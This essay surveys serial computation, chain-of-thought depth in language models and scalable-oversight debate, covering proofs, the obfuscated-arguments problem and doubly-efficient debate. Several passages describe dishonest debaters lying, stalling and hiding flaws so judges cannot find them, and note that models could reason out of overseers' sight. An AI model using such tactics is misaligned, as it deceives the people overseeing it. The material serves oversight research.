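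Every problem in NC is also in P. Most researchers believe that P also contains problems outside NC, but nobody has proved it. The best candidates are the *P-complete* problems. A problem in P is P-complete if copies can quickly translate every other problem in P into it. If anyone found a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem, every problem in P would have one.

The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates for a given string of input bits. An agent can easily work through the gates in order, but there seems to be no general way to skip ahead. Liu and colleagues describe another example, a row of black and white cells that changes repeatedly according to Rule 110. Each cell's new colour depends only on its old colour and those of its two neighbours, so eight rules cover every case. But nobody knows how to predict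 a cell after a million updates without working through roughly a million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention a problem closer to practical reasoning, planning a series of actions whose results are partly random.

There is less theoretical support for thinking that repeated squaring must be done sequentially than there is for these problems. Nobody has shown that repeated squaring is P-complete, so a fast parallel algorithm for it could exist even if P and NC differ.

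### Amdahl's law

Most long tasks contain some steps that have to happen in order and others that copies can share. If a fraction s of the work is serial and N copies share the rest perfectly, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

By Amdahl's law, the steps that must be done in sequence limit how much parallel copies can speed up a task. Suppose that a tenth of a year's thinking is serial and 35,040 copies share the rest. The shared part then takes 13.5 minutes, but the serial part still takes 36.5 days. The total speed-up is just under tenfold, and adding more copies could never raise it above tenfold. If each run lasts fifteen minutes, the serial part also needs 3,504 runs in sequence, with the difficulties of handing over notes from each run to the next.

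To finish the year's work in a day, the agent would have to get the serial part below 1/365 of the total. It could also use faster hardware, which shortens the serial steps too. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that chip designers work on making sequential processors faster as well as more numerous.

### Saving memory without saving time

The time that copies of an agent need when working in parallel is closely tied to the memory that one agent needs when working alone. A single agent can compute the output of a circuit of depth d using about d bits of notes. It computes the first input to the last gate, records it, then computes the second, and it handles every earlier gate the same way. It only has to keep a bit or two for each level, though it may repeat the same work many times.

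A similar result holds in the other direction. Copies working in parallel can find out in about s² rounds whether a machine with s bits of memory gets from one state to another. The machine has at most about 2ˢ possible states. The copies try every possible halfway state at once, then every halfway state of each half, and so on, reaching single steps after about s halvings. Combining the answers takes about s rounds for each halving, which gives the total of about s². The number of copies needed is exponential in s, so this is practical only when s is very small.

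*Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proves that about √(t log t) cells of memory are always enough for a computation of t steps. Such a computation can't use more than about t cells, and for fifty years the best general improvement on that limit was t/log t. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the new bound is about 6 million cells instead of 25 billion. The theorem covers Turing machines with several tapes, and a version of it covers circuits. It isn't known whether it extends to computers that can jump to any place in their memory.

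The proof cuts the computation into blocks of b steps. To work out what happens in one block, an agent needs only the results of a few earlier ones, namely the block just before it and those that last changed the parts of the tapes now in use. This produces a tree, with the final block at the top and the blocks it depends on below. The obvious way to work through the tree stores b bits for each of about t/b levels, which comes to t bits and saves nothing. A method that Cook and Mertz published in 2024 reuses one workspace of about b bits for all the levels and stores only about log b further bits per level. The total is therefore about

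b + (t/b) × log b,

and choosing b near √(t log t) makes this about as small as it can be.

The method is extremely slow. An early block appears in the tree once for every path that leads to it, so the agent recomputes it each time. Each visit also takes a number of operations exponential in b, and b is already in the millions for a trillion-step computation. PENCIL's erasing rule is far quicker, but it can't reduce the memory below what the original computation used.

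Copies can't turn the saving in memory into a saving in time either. By the argument about halfway states, a computation that uses s bits of memory takes about s² parallel rounds. With s = √(t log t), this is t log t rounds, which is more than the original t steps. The best general method known reduces t steps to about t/log t rounds, and may need an exponential number of processors. As Williams points out, a theorem that reduced the memory clearly below √t would also give a better parallel speed-up.

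### What extra reasoning gives a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that Google's largest Gemma 3 model performs at most 11,662 operations in sequence per token. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to this limit. A model can perform more operations in sequence by writing a *chain of thought*, intermediate text that it reads back before answering. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens raises the limit to about 117 million.

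The depth per token has changed little as models have improved. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that it has grown slowly in models with public weights. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Newer models therefore get most of their extra serial computation by generating text, which overseers can read. A model whose internal states were fed back into it could do long serial reasoning that overseers couldn't read, so Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report the depth of their models.

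Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how the number of intermediate steps affects what a transformer can compute:

| Intermediate steps for an input of length n | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only some that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most those solvable with about log n memory |
| About n | All those solvable by a machine with a fixed number of states, and possibly more |
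| Any polynomial in n | Exactly those in P |

For example, a machine with five states can track a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long list of swaps. A transformer that writes down the ball's position after each swap can do this for lists of every length, but one that answers immediately can't, assuming a standard conjecture is true. With no limit on how much it can write, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine by recording each step, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains.

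These proofs assume an idealized form of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to look up earlier tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal also let the numerical precision grow slowly with the length of the text. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes a related result by Li and colleagues that needs only fixed precision. All of these results show that suitable transformers exist, but not that training will produce them.

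A transformer is also more limited than cooperating copies. Copies given a million swaps can combine the first two into a single rearrangement of the cups, the next two into another, and so on. They keep combining the results in pairs and finish in 20 rounds, as they did with the sum. Tracking the cups is therefore far from inherently serial, even though it needs more depth than one pass through a transformer provides.

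### One long chain against many short ones

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, compared one long chain of thought with many short ones. A model receives a shuffled list of links between points, a starting point and two possible destinations, and must decide which destination the starting point connects to. They proved that a transformer can always do this with a chain of polynomial length. If the chains have a fixed length, a majority vote among any polynomial number of them becomes no better than guessing as the network of points grows. The second result relies on an unproved but standard conjecture about complexity classes.

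They also studied a simplified model in which each step of reasoning reveals one point's neighbours. Suppose the network consists of two separate paths of length 100. A chain of 99 steps always finds the answer, while a chain of 49 or fewer steps is right exactly half the time. Nobody has proved that transformers reason like this, but in experiments on such networks, current reasoning models also needed chains of a minimum length, and voting among shorter chains didn't help.

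Another kind of network has forks, with a short route, a long route and a dead end. A small transformer trained to write only the shortest path can't determine which route is best, so it succeeds about as often as random choices would. Its success rate is about one in 768 with five stages, and each further stage divides that rate by four. With five stages, the model would need about 1,770 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, and something would still have to pick out the correct attempt. A model of the same size trained to write out its whole search, including wrong turns, solved every test in a single longer chain.

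Training can also produce longer chains. One model, trained on examples that gave only a direct path, produced a valid path for 21% of three-stage networks. After four rounds of training on its own successful answers, it did so for 92%. Its chains grew longer as it improved because it had learned to recover from wrong turns.

However, copies that share their results can do much of this task in parallel. They can first find all points two links apart, then four, then eight, and so cover a path of length 100 in seven rounds. The experiments are therefore evidence against having copies work separately and then vote, but not against having them build on each other's answers. Mirtaheri and colleagues also say that longer chains bring diminishing returns, so extra attempts eventually help more than extra length.

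Ordinary tests provide similar evidence. Liu and colleagues cite experiments on four mathematics benchmarks in which longer chains of reasoning consistently beat majority voting with the same number of tokens. On a set of hard science questions, accuracy kept rising with longer chains until the context window was full, while accuracy with voting levelled off.

A problem can have a minimum serial depth even if longer chains of thought sometimes lead to less accurate answers. A chain that is too short can't contain the necessary steps, but one much longer than other attempts at the same question may be long because the model went wrong. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), models answered the same question many times. On mathematics benchmarks, choosing the answer with the shortest chain raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage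 points over choosing one at random. Choosing the longest chain lowered average accuracy over all the benchmarks by 5.4 to 18.8 points. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes competition problems on which accuracy rises with the length of the chain up to a point and then falls.

### How serial is human reflection?

No one knows how much of a long deliberation about ethics, strategy or science is deeply serial. Liu and colleagues argue that mathematical reasoning is deeply serial, partly on the grounds that school word problems resemble the circuit value problem, since in both each calculation uses the results of earlier ones. But a school problem has only a few steps, and P-completeness concerns the worst cases as problems grow. They acknowledge that a parallel method might handle most cases that occur in practice, and that an approximate answer might be good enough.

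In the worst case, planning far ahead in strategy has to be done one step at a time, but people rarely plan that way. A chess player looks a few moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is, instead of working through the rest of the game. The estimate may be wrong, and the player may have needed years of experience to make it.

Science includes both parallel and sequential work. Copies can easily divide up the testing of 10,000 compounds, but a researcher may only think of the right experiment after the previous one has failed. Some of that delay is spent waiting for the experiment to run, which neither more copies nor faster thinking can shorten. A discovery that took decades may have a short explanation, just as the squarings have a shortcut for someone who knows the factors, but that doesn't mean anyone could have found the explanation quickly.

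Ethics is the hardest case to judge. If Carlsmith is right that a person's conclusions depend on the order of their experiences, an agent may have to go through a particular sequence of experiences to learn where it leads. But if different sequences tend to lead to similar conclusions, copies could go through many of them in parallel, and each copy might need only a short one. The experiments on long and short chains can't settle this, because they use problems whose answers the researchers already know.

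## What a judge with little time can verify when the debaters are perfect

A calculation that takes a million steps can contain a mistake that takes one step to check. If one debater writes out the whole calculation and the other points to a line that doesn't follow from the line before, the judge can check those two lines and ignore the rest. This requires one debater who has done the long work and another who wants to find fault with it.

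### The debate game

Irving and colleagues describe debate as a zero-sum game between two agents, Alice and Bob. Both receive a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing.

Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". The judge can't compare every destination, but can compare these two, and prefers Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They stop when one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

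In the debate about where to go on vacation, Alice and Bob follow a single line of argument, whereas friends would talk about beaches, prices and the weather in February. An agent that switches to another answer loses. If Alice had responded to "Bali" with "Wait, Hawaii!", Bob should have won, because he had already shown that her first answer, Alaska, wasn't the best choice. The full justification for an answer is a huge tree of arguments and counter-arguments, and this rule lets the judge read just one path through it. The path is good evidence about the tree only if both agents make the best available statement at every turn. Lying must also be harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a claim to be tested in each setting.

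Developers would mainly use debate for training. Once the agents have learned to give answers that survive a debate, users can take the first answer without the rest of the debate.

### From NP to PSPACE

To find out how much a debate can settle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads a question q and whatever the agents have said, and then outputs "yes" or "no". With no help, H can answer only questions in P. If a single expert offers a proof x for H to check, H can settle questions of the form

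∃x H(q, x),

which means "there is an x that makes H say yes". These are the questions in NP.

A small game shows why one expert may not be enough. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last stone wins. An expert who claims that the first player can force a win can't prove it by showing a game that the first player won, because the second player may have played badly. The claim is

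∃x ∀y ∃z H(x, y, z),

or "there is a first move x such that, for every reply y, there is a move z that takes the last stone". It is true. The first player takes one stone, and whether the second player then takes one or two, the first player can take the rest.

With four stones, the expert can list both replies. With 100 stones there are about 5.7 × 10²⁰ possible games, and a list covering every reply would be far too long to read. But two debaters can settle the question by playing a single game of at most 100 moves. The judge only has to check that every move was legal and see who took the last stone. If both play perfectly, the winner is the one who could force a win. (This particular game has a shortcut, which is to leave a multiple of three stones. Nobody knows such a shortcut for Go.)

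Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, debates between perfect players can settle every question in PSPACE. The theorem lets the designer choose a different judge for each problem, so it doesn't show that any one judge can handle them all.

### A trillion steps in forty rounds

Suppose Alice claims that a computation with 2⁴⁰ steps (about 1.1 trillion) ends in a particular state, and Bob says she is wrong. They and the judge agree on the starting state and on the rule that produces each state from the one before. A judge who checked one step per second would need about 35,000 years to check them all.

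Alice has to name the state at the midpoint, after 549,755,813,888 steps. Bob then says which half contains a mistake. Alice names the state in the middle of that half, Bob chooses again, and they repeat this until one step is left. The disputed stretch is about a billion steps after ten rounds, about a million after 20, 1,024 after 30 and a single step after 40. The judge applies the rule once to the state Alice claims came before that step and checks whether the result is the state she claims came after.

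If Alice's final state is wrong, a perfect Bob will always beat her. When she names the midpoint state correctly, the second half contains a mistake, because it starts from a true state and ends in a false one. When she names it wrongly, the first half contains a mistake. Bob has done the whole computation, so he knows which half to choose. If Alice's final state is right, she can give the true state every time, and the last step will be valid whichever halves Bob chooses.

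The method works only if each named state is short enough to write down, however long the computation runs, and contains everything the next step depends on. The positions of the disks in the Towers of Hanoi meet both conditions, so 20 rounds would be enough to find a bad move among the million or so needed for 20 disks. A person's state of mind after six months of thinking meets neither condition. But if the person works as a chain of 35,040 fifteen-minute runs, the notes between runs can serve as the states. Sixteen rounds would then narrow the dispute to one run, which the judge could check by repeating fifteen minutes of work.

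However, the next state must also follow from the current one without any element of chance, and two runs with the same notes may write different things. Irving and colleagues point out that Alice could exploit this. Suppose she has to simulate 1,000 coin tosses and claims that they all came up heads. The probability of that is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but Bob can't win by picking out one toss, since heads is a plausible result for any single toss. He could point to the total in this case, but in general there may be no such sign that a result is implausible. Fixing all the random choices in advance as part of the question would make the computation deterministic. Irving and colleagues doubt that real agents could learn to debate such a computation, and they leave the problem open.

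The judge doesn't have to understand everything in the disputed step. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, and Bob says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute to a simple inference, such as whether two uniqueness claims together imply a third. A judge may be able to check the logical form of that inference without knowing what the terms mean. Because Alice said where the *first* mistake is, she can't respond by rejecting one earlier statement after another. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can judge such disputes reliably.

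#### How much the judge has to read

The states in a debate may still be too long for the judge to read comfortably. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduce the reading by having Alice carry out the judge's own calculation too. She writes it as a circuit and gives the value of every gate. Bob writes the position of one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that position, the value Alice gave for the gate and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with m gates, this comes to

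log₂ m + 3 bits.

Since m is a polynomial in the length of the input, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of that length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that about 20 bits are enough for a million-bit input. That is a best case, because it is roughly the minimum for any question whose answer depends on the whole input. If the judge's calculation takes n² gates for an input of n bits, the judge reads 43 bits. In both cases, the judge reads far less than Alice has to write and Bob has to search.

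#### Why not use one expert?

In theory, a judge can reach PSPACE with only one debater. A theorem shows that one untrusted expert can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true answer in PSPACE, if the judge can ask random questions and accepts a tiny chance of error. The proof turns the computation into algebra, so it needs access to the inner workings of each step.

This is a problem if some steps are queries to an oracle such as human judgement, which nobody can rewrite as algebra. With a typical oracle, one expert can no longer convince the judge of everything that a computation with polynomial memory could work out using the same oracle. Two debaters still can, because if the step they dispute is an oracle query, the judge can check it by asking the oracle that one question. Irving therefore considers such a method interesting only if its guarantee still holds when an oracle is added.

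### Which classes other training methods reach

Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, applied the same analysis to other ways of training AI systems with human help. He assumes that the person can solve any problem in P and nothing harder, that the person can consult the model during training, and that training produces a model that is optimal by its own standard, however much computation that takes. A training method reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the person has some strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. With his later revision, the main results are:

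| Training method | Class it reaches | What makes this possible |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the unaided person | P | The person's own ability |
| Debate | PSPACE | A polynomial number of turns |
| Amplification with weak HCH | EXP | Short messages, but a tree of any depth |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Questions to separate copies of a debater |
| Amplification with strong HCH | R | Pointers to text of any length |

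These results are lower bounds, so a method might reach further. Amplification here means training a model until its answer to every question is exactly what the person would say with the model's help. Methods in which the person scores the model's answers instead of writing answers also reach EXP.

Hubinger first proved that weak HCH reaches PSPACE. In that proof, each copy receives the complete state of a Turing machine, carries out one step and sends the new state to the next copy. The chain can be exponentially long, but each message must contain the machine's whole tape, so the method only works for computations that need polynomial memory.

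His revised proof avoids sending the tape. A copy that receives a question such as "What is the machine doing at step i?" asks other copies what the machine was doing at step i − 1 and which symbols were at and beside its reading position, then applies the machine's rule. Those copies ask about step i − 2, and so on back to the start, which every copy knows. The messages stay short because even a step number as large as 2¹⁰⁰ takes only about 100 binary digits to write. Weak HCH can therefore solve every problem in EXP. It can't solve problems outside EXP if every chain of questions ends, because there are only exponentially many short questions, and an exponential-time program could fill in a table of all the answers.

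Irving's own list nevertheless puts amplification at PSPACE. Irving and colleagues model it as a tree whose depth is at most polynomial. One machine can work through such a tree with little memory because it only has to store information about the branch it is exploring. The tree in the revised proof may be 2¹⁰⁰ levels deep, in which case storing one branch would take exponential memory. Both results are correct, but they describe different trees. The shallower tree is closer to anything a developer could approximate, though its number of copies can still be exponential.

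Cross-examination lets a debate handle proofs that are too long to write out. Suppose Alice claims that an exponentially long proof exists. Bob finds a place where it fails and names the few symbols involved. The judge then asks a separate copy of Alice for each symbol, and no copy knows what the others are being asked. The copies can't adjust their answers to fit Bob's objection, so they have to answer as if from one fixed proof. If Alice's claim is false, that proof contains a mistake that Bob can find.

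R is the class of all yes-or-no questions that some program is certain to answer eventually, with no limit on time or memory. Strong HCH reaches R if nobody can tamper with what its pointers refer to, because, as Ought argued, pointers let the tree carry out any computation. Irving suspects that R overstates what methods like these can achieve, given practical obstacles such as the limited supply of human data.

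A higher class in the table doesn't mean a better training method. One reader of Hubinger's post found the proofs for HCH less persuasive than the original proof for debate, because nobody expects people in HCH to answer hard questions by simulating a Turing machine. Debaters, by contrast, would be expected to narrow a disagreement down to one point in practice, as they do in the debate proof.

### The objection from unattainable optimal play

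All these results describe perfect models. A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that this undermines their use in safety, because perfect versions of HCH and debate would solve problems outside P, which no physical machine can do. The existing arguments that these methods are safe are about those perfect versions, which nobody can build, so they don't establish that a system somebody trains would be safe.

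The argument assumes that P and PSPACE differ, which is unproved. It also uses complexity classes too loosely. As another commenter pointed out, a person can solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses even though the general problem is NP-complete, but can't multiply a trillion numbers even though that problem is in P.

The objection does not depend on complexity theory, since Irving and colleagues themselves say that no practical system can achieve optimal play. They hope that agents close to optimal play would still try to be honest and merely miss some arguments, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

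Hubinger accepted that conclusions about optimal models don't necessarily carry over to real ones. He argued that this wasn't necessarily bad for the methods, because it only means people have to find guarantees that hold for models that aren't optimal. A defender compared the theorems to proofs that a learning algorithm would find the best policy with unlimited data and computation. No real system meets those conditions, but engineers still have more reason to trust an algorithm with such a proof than one without.

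This is a good reason to study debate, but not to rely on a trained debater, because being close to optimal may not be enough. Suppose Alice is lying in the forty-round debate, and Bob picks the wrong half 1% of the time. If Alice always keeps her mistakes to one half, a single wrong choice leaves Bob with a half in which all her claims are true, so she can be honest from then on and win. Bob chooses correctly in all forty rounds with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. To win 99% of such debates, he would have to choose wrongly only about once in 4,000 rounds.

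Imperfect debaters may also behave in ways the theorem doesn't cover. A Go player who is losing may start a risky fight, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. Irving and colleagues expect a debater who is behind to gamble similarly, perhaps by telling a bold lie. Such a gamble never helps against a perfect opponent and an error-free judge.

Imperfect play can still be informative. An amateur who watches one game between two professionals gets some evidence about which is stronger, although neither plays perfectly. Hubinger's reply is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't establish guarantees for trained systems. Later work, including *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, looks for guarantees that hold when the debaters also have limited computation.

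### When the truth is the winning answer

Perfect debaters try to win, so they will defend a false answer if the judge is likely to accept it. Irving and colleagues tested this with nearly perfect debaters and a weak judge, a small neural network that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest agent and a liar, both using extensive search, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge was then right 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name one false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if the liar could change its claim during the debate. Many of the liar's wins came from claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The agents could only reveal pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest agent couldn't show the blank space where an 8 would have had a line.

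*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a more general version of this game. The world is a long list of facts, and the debaters take turns revealing one fact each. They can choose which facts to reveal but can't lie about them, because the judge could check. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly on each fact, but ignores that a debater selected it. If each debater has N turns and the answer depends on at most N facts, perfect debaters give the true answer, since either could reveal everything relevant. If the answer depends on even one more fact, the result can be as wrong as possible.

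For example, suppose a bridge is safe only if all 20 of its bolts are sound. All of them are, but the judge thinks each has an even chance of being faulty. With nine turns, the honest debater can show that nine bolts are sound, while the other debater reveals facts about the paint. The judge still doesn't know whether the other 11 bolts are sound, and so puts the chance that the bridge is safe at 1 in 2,048. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

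Other questions are unstable. If the judge wants to know whether the number of faulty bolts is even, each newly revealed faulty bolt reverses the answer. A judge who thinks faults are rare will be confident after every turn that no more remain, and will keep changing their mind. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, which the honest debater then has to spend one or more turns explaining.

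These failures depend heavily on the rule that debaters may reveal only single facts. In the original game, the honest debater could say "All 20 bolts are sound", and the opponent would have to name a faulty one for the judge to inspect, which would settle the question in one exchange. If they disagreed about the number of faulty bolts, the debaters could repeatedly divide the bridge in half and reach a single bolt in five rounds. Kovařík and Carey also think that broad claims that bind the debater making them are critical to the success of debate. Stalling is harder when an agent loses as soon as its chosen objection fails, although the judge then has to recognise the failure.

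Kovařík and Carey suggest identifying untrustworthy debates by checking how much the result depends on who speaks last. In their model, a large advantage for the last speaker suggests that the result is probably far from the truth. But a small advantage doesn't show that the result is accurate. In the bridge example, the judge's final estimate is 1 in 2,048 whoever speaks last.

Short debates do better when each further fact matters much less than the one before. In one version of the model, each turn reveals a single binary digit of a fact, and each fact in the list can affect the answer half as much as the previous one. If the answer can vary by at most L, the error after N turns each is no more than

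L / 2^⌊√N⌋,

where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With 100 turns each, this is about a thousandth of L.

When the facts are independent pieces of evidence, their effects on the judge's log-odds add up. Each debater then presents their strongest evidence, and it makes no difference who speaks last. But the judge can be badly wrong if one side has a few strong points and the other has many weak ones. Suppose the judge starts undecided, three facts each add 2 to the log-odds of "yes", and 100 facts each subtract 0.1. Given all the evidence, the probability of "yes" is about 2%. After three turns each, the judge has heard all the strong points but only three of the weak ones, and gives "yes" a probability of 99.7%.

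Irving and colleagues would let a debater state the total weight of the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of it. That would correct the error in this example, because the total is just the sum of the weights. They say it isn't clear that the method would work when people have to combine evidence in more complicated ways.

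## Debate when the debaters are limited too

In the forty-round debate about a trillion-step computation, Bob always knew which half to choose because he had done the whole computation. A debater with limited computing power may know that an answer is wrong without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. If Bob has to guess in every round, his chance of reaching the one bad step may be as low as one in a trillion, so Alice would almost always win with a false answer.

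### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe running into this problem while testing debate with human judges and debaters. They call a dishonest argument *obfuscated* if it has a few flawed steps among so many sound ones that neither side can find the flaws.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has published. The honest debater can prove that it isn't prime with a fast test that doesn't reveal its factors. A small number such as 8,051 shows how such a test works. If 8,051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 2,274, which takes about a dozen squarings and a few doublings to work out. So 8,051 can't be prime, but 2,274 gives no obvious hint of the factors 83 and 97.

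The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false. If the honest debater could reliably tell which, they could repeat the process with other values of X and close in on a factor, which nobody knows how to do for a number this large. The honest debater can therefore say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof that the fast test works.

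Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, while a mistake in a short proof would be easy to find, so an opponent's failure to point to a flaw supports only the honest side's argument. They were more worried by physics questions, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. They believe they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, and that these looked no different from honest ones.

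A debater can defend a false answer by finding a sub-claim that would support it, that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that sub-claim the same way, and so on. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost any conclusion.

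Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano drew up two that each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument worked out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to side with the honest debater. Checking claims at random doesn't help much, because if one step in 10,000 is flawed, a judge who checks 100 of them has a 1% chance of finding it.

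Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to search it for flaws, or robust enough to still hold if it has a few. They think many important decisions can't be justified by either kind. An expert may rightly be 90% confident in something because of long experience, but be unable to write down a case that a layperson could check step by step. Similarly, an AI model may have learned concepts that let it answer a question quickly but don't help it find the flaw in someone else's argument.

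### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to allow only arguments that the honest debater has enough time to check completely. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies a computation of T steps, some of which ask for human judgement. One debater, Alice, runs the computation and writes a transcript. The other, Bob, reads it and names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The method is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less.

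The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If Alice is honest, every step is right, so she wins whichever step Bob names. If she is lying about the result, at least one step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and Bob can find it by checking all T steps. More computing power can't make the wrong step right, and Alice can't hide that step inside a huge claim that she never has to spell out. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post about this work, the honest debater does at most a logarithmic factor more work than solving the problem takes.

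The three main protocols require the following resources, ignoring constant factors. S is the memory that the computation uses, l is the length of a question to a person, and K measures how sensitive the result is to human judgements.

| Protocol | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice names midpoints and Bob chooses halves | T log T | S log T | Constant |
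| Alice writes the transcript, with cross-examination | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| The same, when human judgements vary at random | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

With cross-examination, the judge reads only selected parts of the transcript, so the judge's work no longer depends on how much memory the computation uses.

During training, the debaters predict what people would say from what they have learned about human judgement. Real people answer only the questions the judge asks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts contracts, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. An expert can't read every draft in full, but a rater could read the few sentences in dispute, whose number doesn't grow with the contract's length. After training, no human takes part, and users trust Alice's output as long as Bob doesn't object.

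#### Human judgements that vary

People give different answers to the same question, so the computation is partly random. In the original game, Alice could exploit this by claiming that a coin came up heads 1,000 times in a row. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this by having Alice give only the probability p that the next bit is 1, instead of choosing the bit herself. Each debater then gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other, and they add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If the result is at most p, the next bit is 1.

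For example, if p is 0.75 and the numbers are 0.71 and 0.46, the sum is 1.17. Dropping the whole part leaves 0.17, which is less than p, so the bit is 1. The fractional part is uniformly random if at least one of the numbers is, so a dishonest debater can't control it. Alice can still lie about p, but Bob can challenge that, and the judge can then ask many people the question and compare their answers with p.

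Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions exclude studies with clear flaws. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a three-quarters chance that a person would find it flawed. If Bob objects, raters judge the study, and Alice wins the dispute if close to three quarters of them find it flawed.

Small errors in these probabilities can add up. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if 1,000 judgements are all "yes". Raising the probability of each "yes" from 99.9% to 100% raises the probability that the plan is acceptable from 37% to 100%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a computation K-Lipschitz if changing every human probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than K × δ. For this plan, K must be more than 630. The method saves human judgements only when K is much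 smaller than √T.

The "constant" number of judgements in the proof is very large even when K is small. For K = 1, the formula gives about 20 million samples to settle one dispute. The constants are not meant to be practical, and a looser standard would need far fewer samples. But estimating a percentage to within one point still takes almost 10,000 ratings. The honest side is also guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, so the debate has to be repeated to get a reliable answer.

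The stricter limitation is that a person with enough time must be able to check the whole argument. Alice can propose her own plan, but her justification for it must be complete and short enough to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a powerful AI may reach conclusions that have no such justification. Their method also requires debaters to predict human judgements very accurately, and the researchers leave open what happens when people are systematically wrong about some questions.

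### Why human judgement makes a second debater useful

IP = PSPACE, the theorem that one untrusted expert is enough for PSPACE, fails when the computation includes questions to a person, because its proof replaces logic with arithmetic. "True" becomes 1, "false" becomes 0, "x and y" becomes x × y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The expert's claim then becomes a claim about a polynomial, and the proof relies on the polynomial's values when x is a number like 5 or 317, for which there is no corresponding question a person could answer.

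Encoding true-or-false answers as a polynomial makes lies easy to catch. Two different polynomials of degree 100 in one variable agree at no more than 100 points. If the judge tests a false polynomial at a point chosen at random from a billion, the chance of missing the lie is at most one in ten million. Changing a single answer changes the polynomial almost everywhere, so the judge doesn't need to know where the lie is.

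We know of no formula for human judgement that could be turned into a polynomial. Someone who can judge whether a clause in a contract is fair can't say what the answer would be if the letters of the clause were replaced by arbitrary numbers. A result *relativizes* if it remains true when everyone involved can query the same oracle. The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE relativizes, but IP = PSPACE doesn't.

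A better proof can't remove the problem entirely. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient method with a single expert works for every computation with an oracle. To see why, suppose the final answer is whether an odd number of a million human judgements are "yes". An expert who changes one judgement reverses the answer. A judge who checks 100 judgements at random has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching the change. But if a second debater points to the changed judgement, the judge needs to check only that one.

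### Conditions under which one expert is enough

Chen and colleagues show that a judge doesn't need the second debater if no small set of judgements can decide the answer. They call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the definition allows for the later changes that result. They argue that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their answers doesn't mean much. Asking several people each question and taking the majority answer can make a computation more robust.

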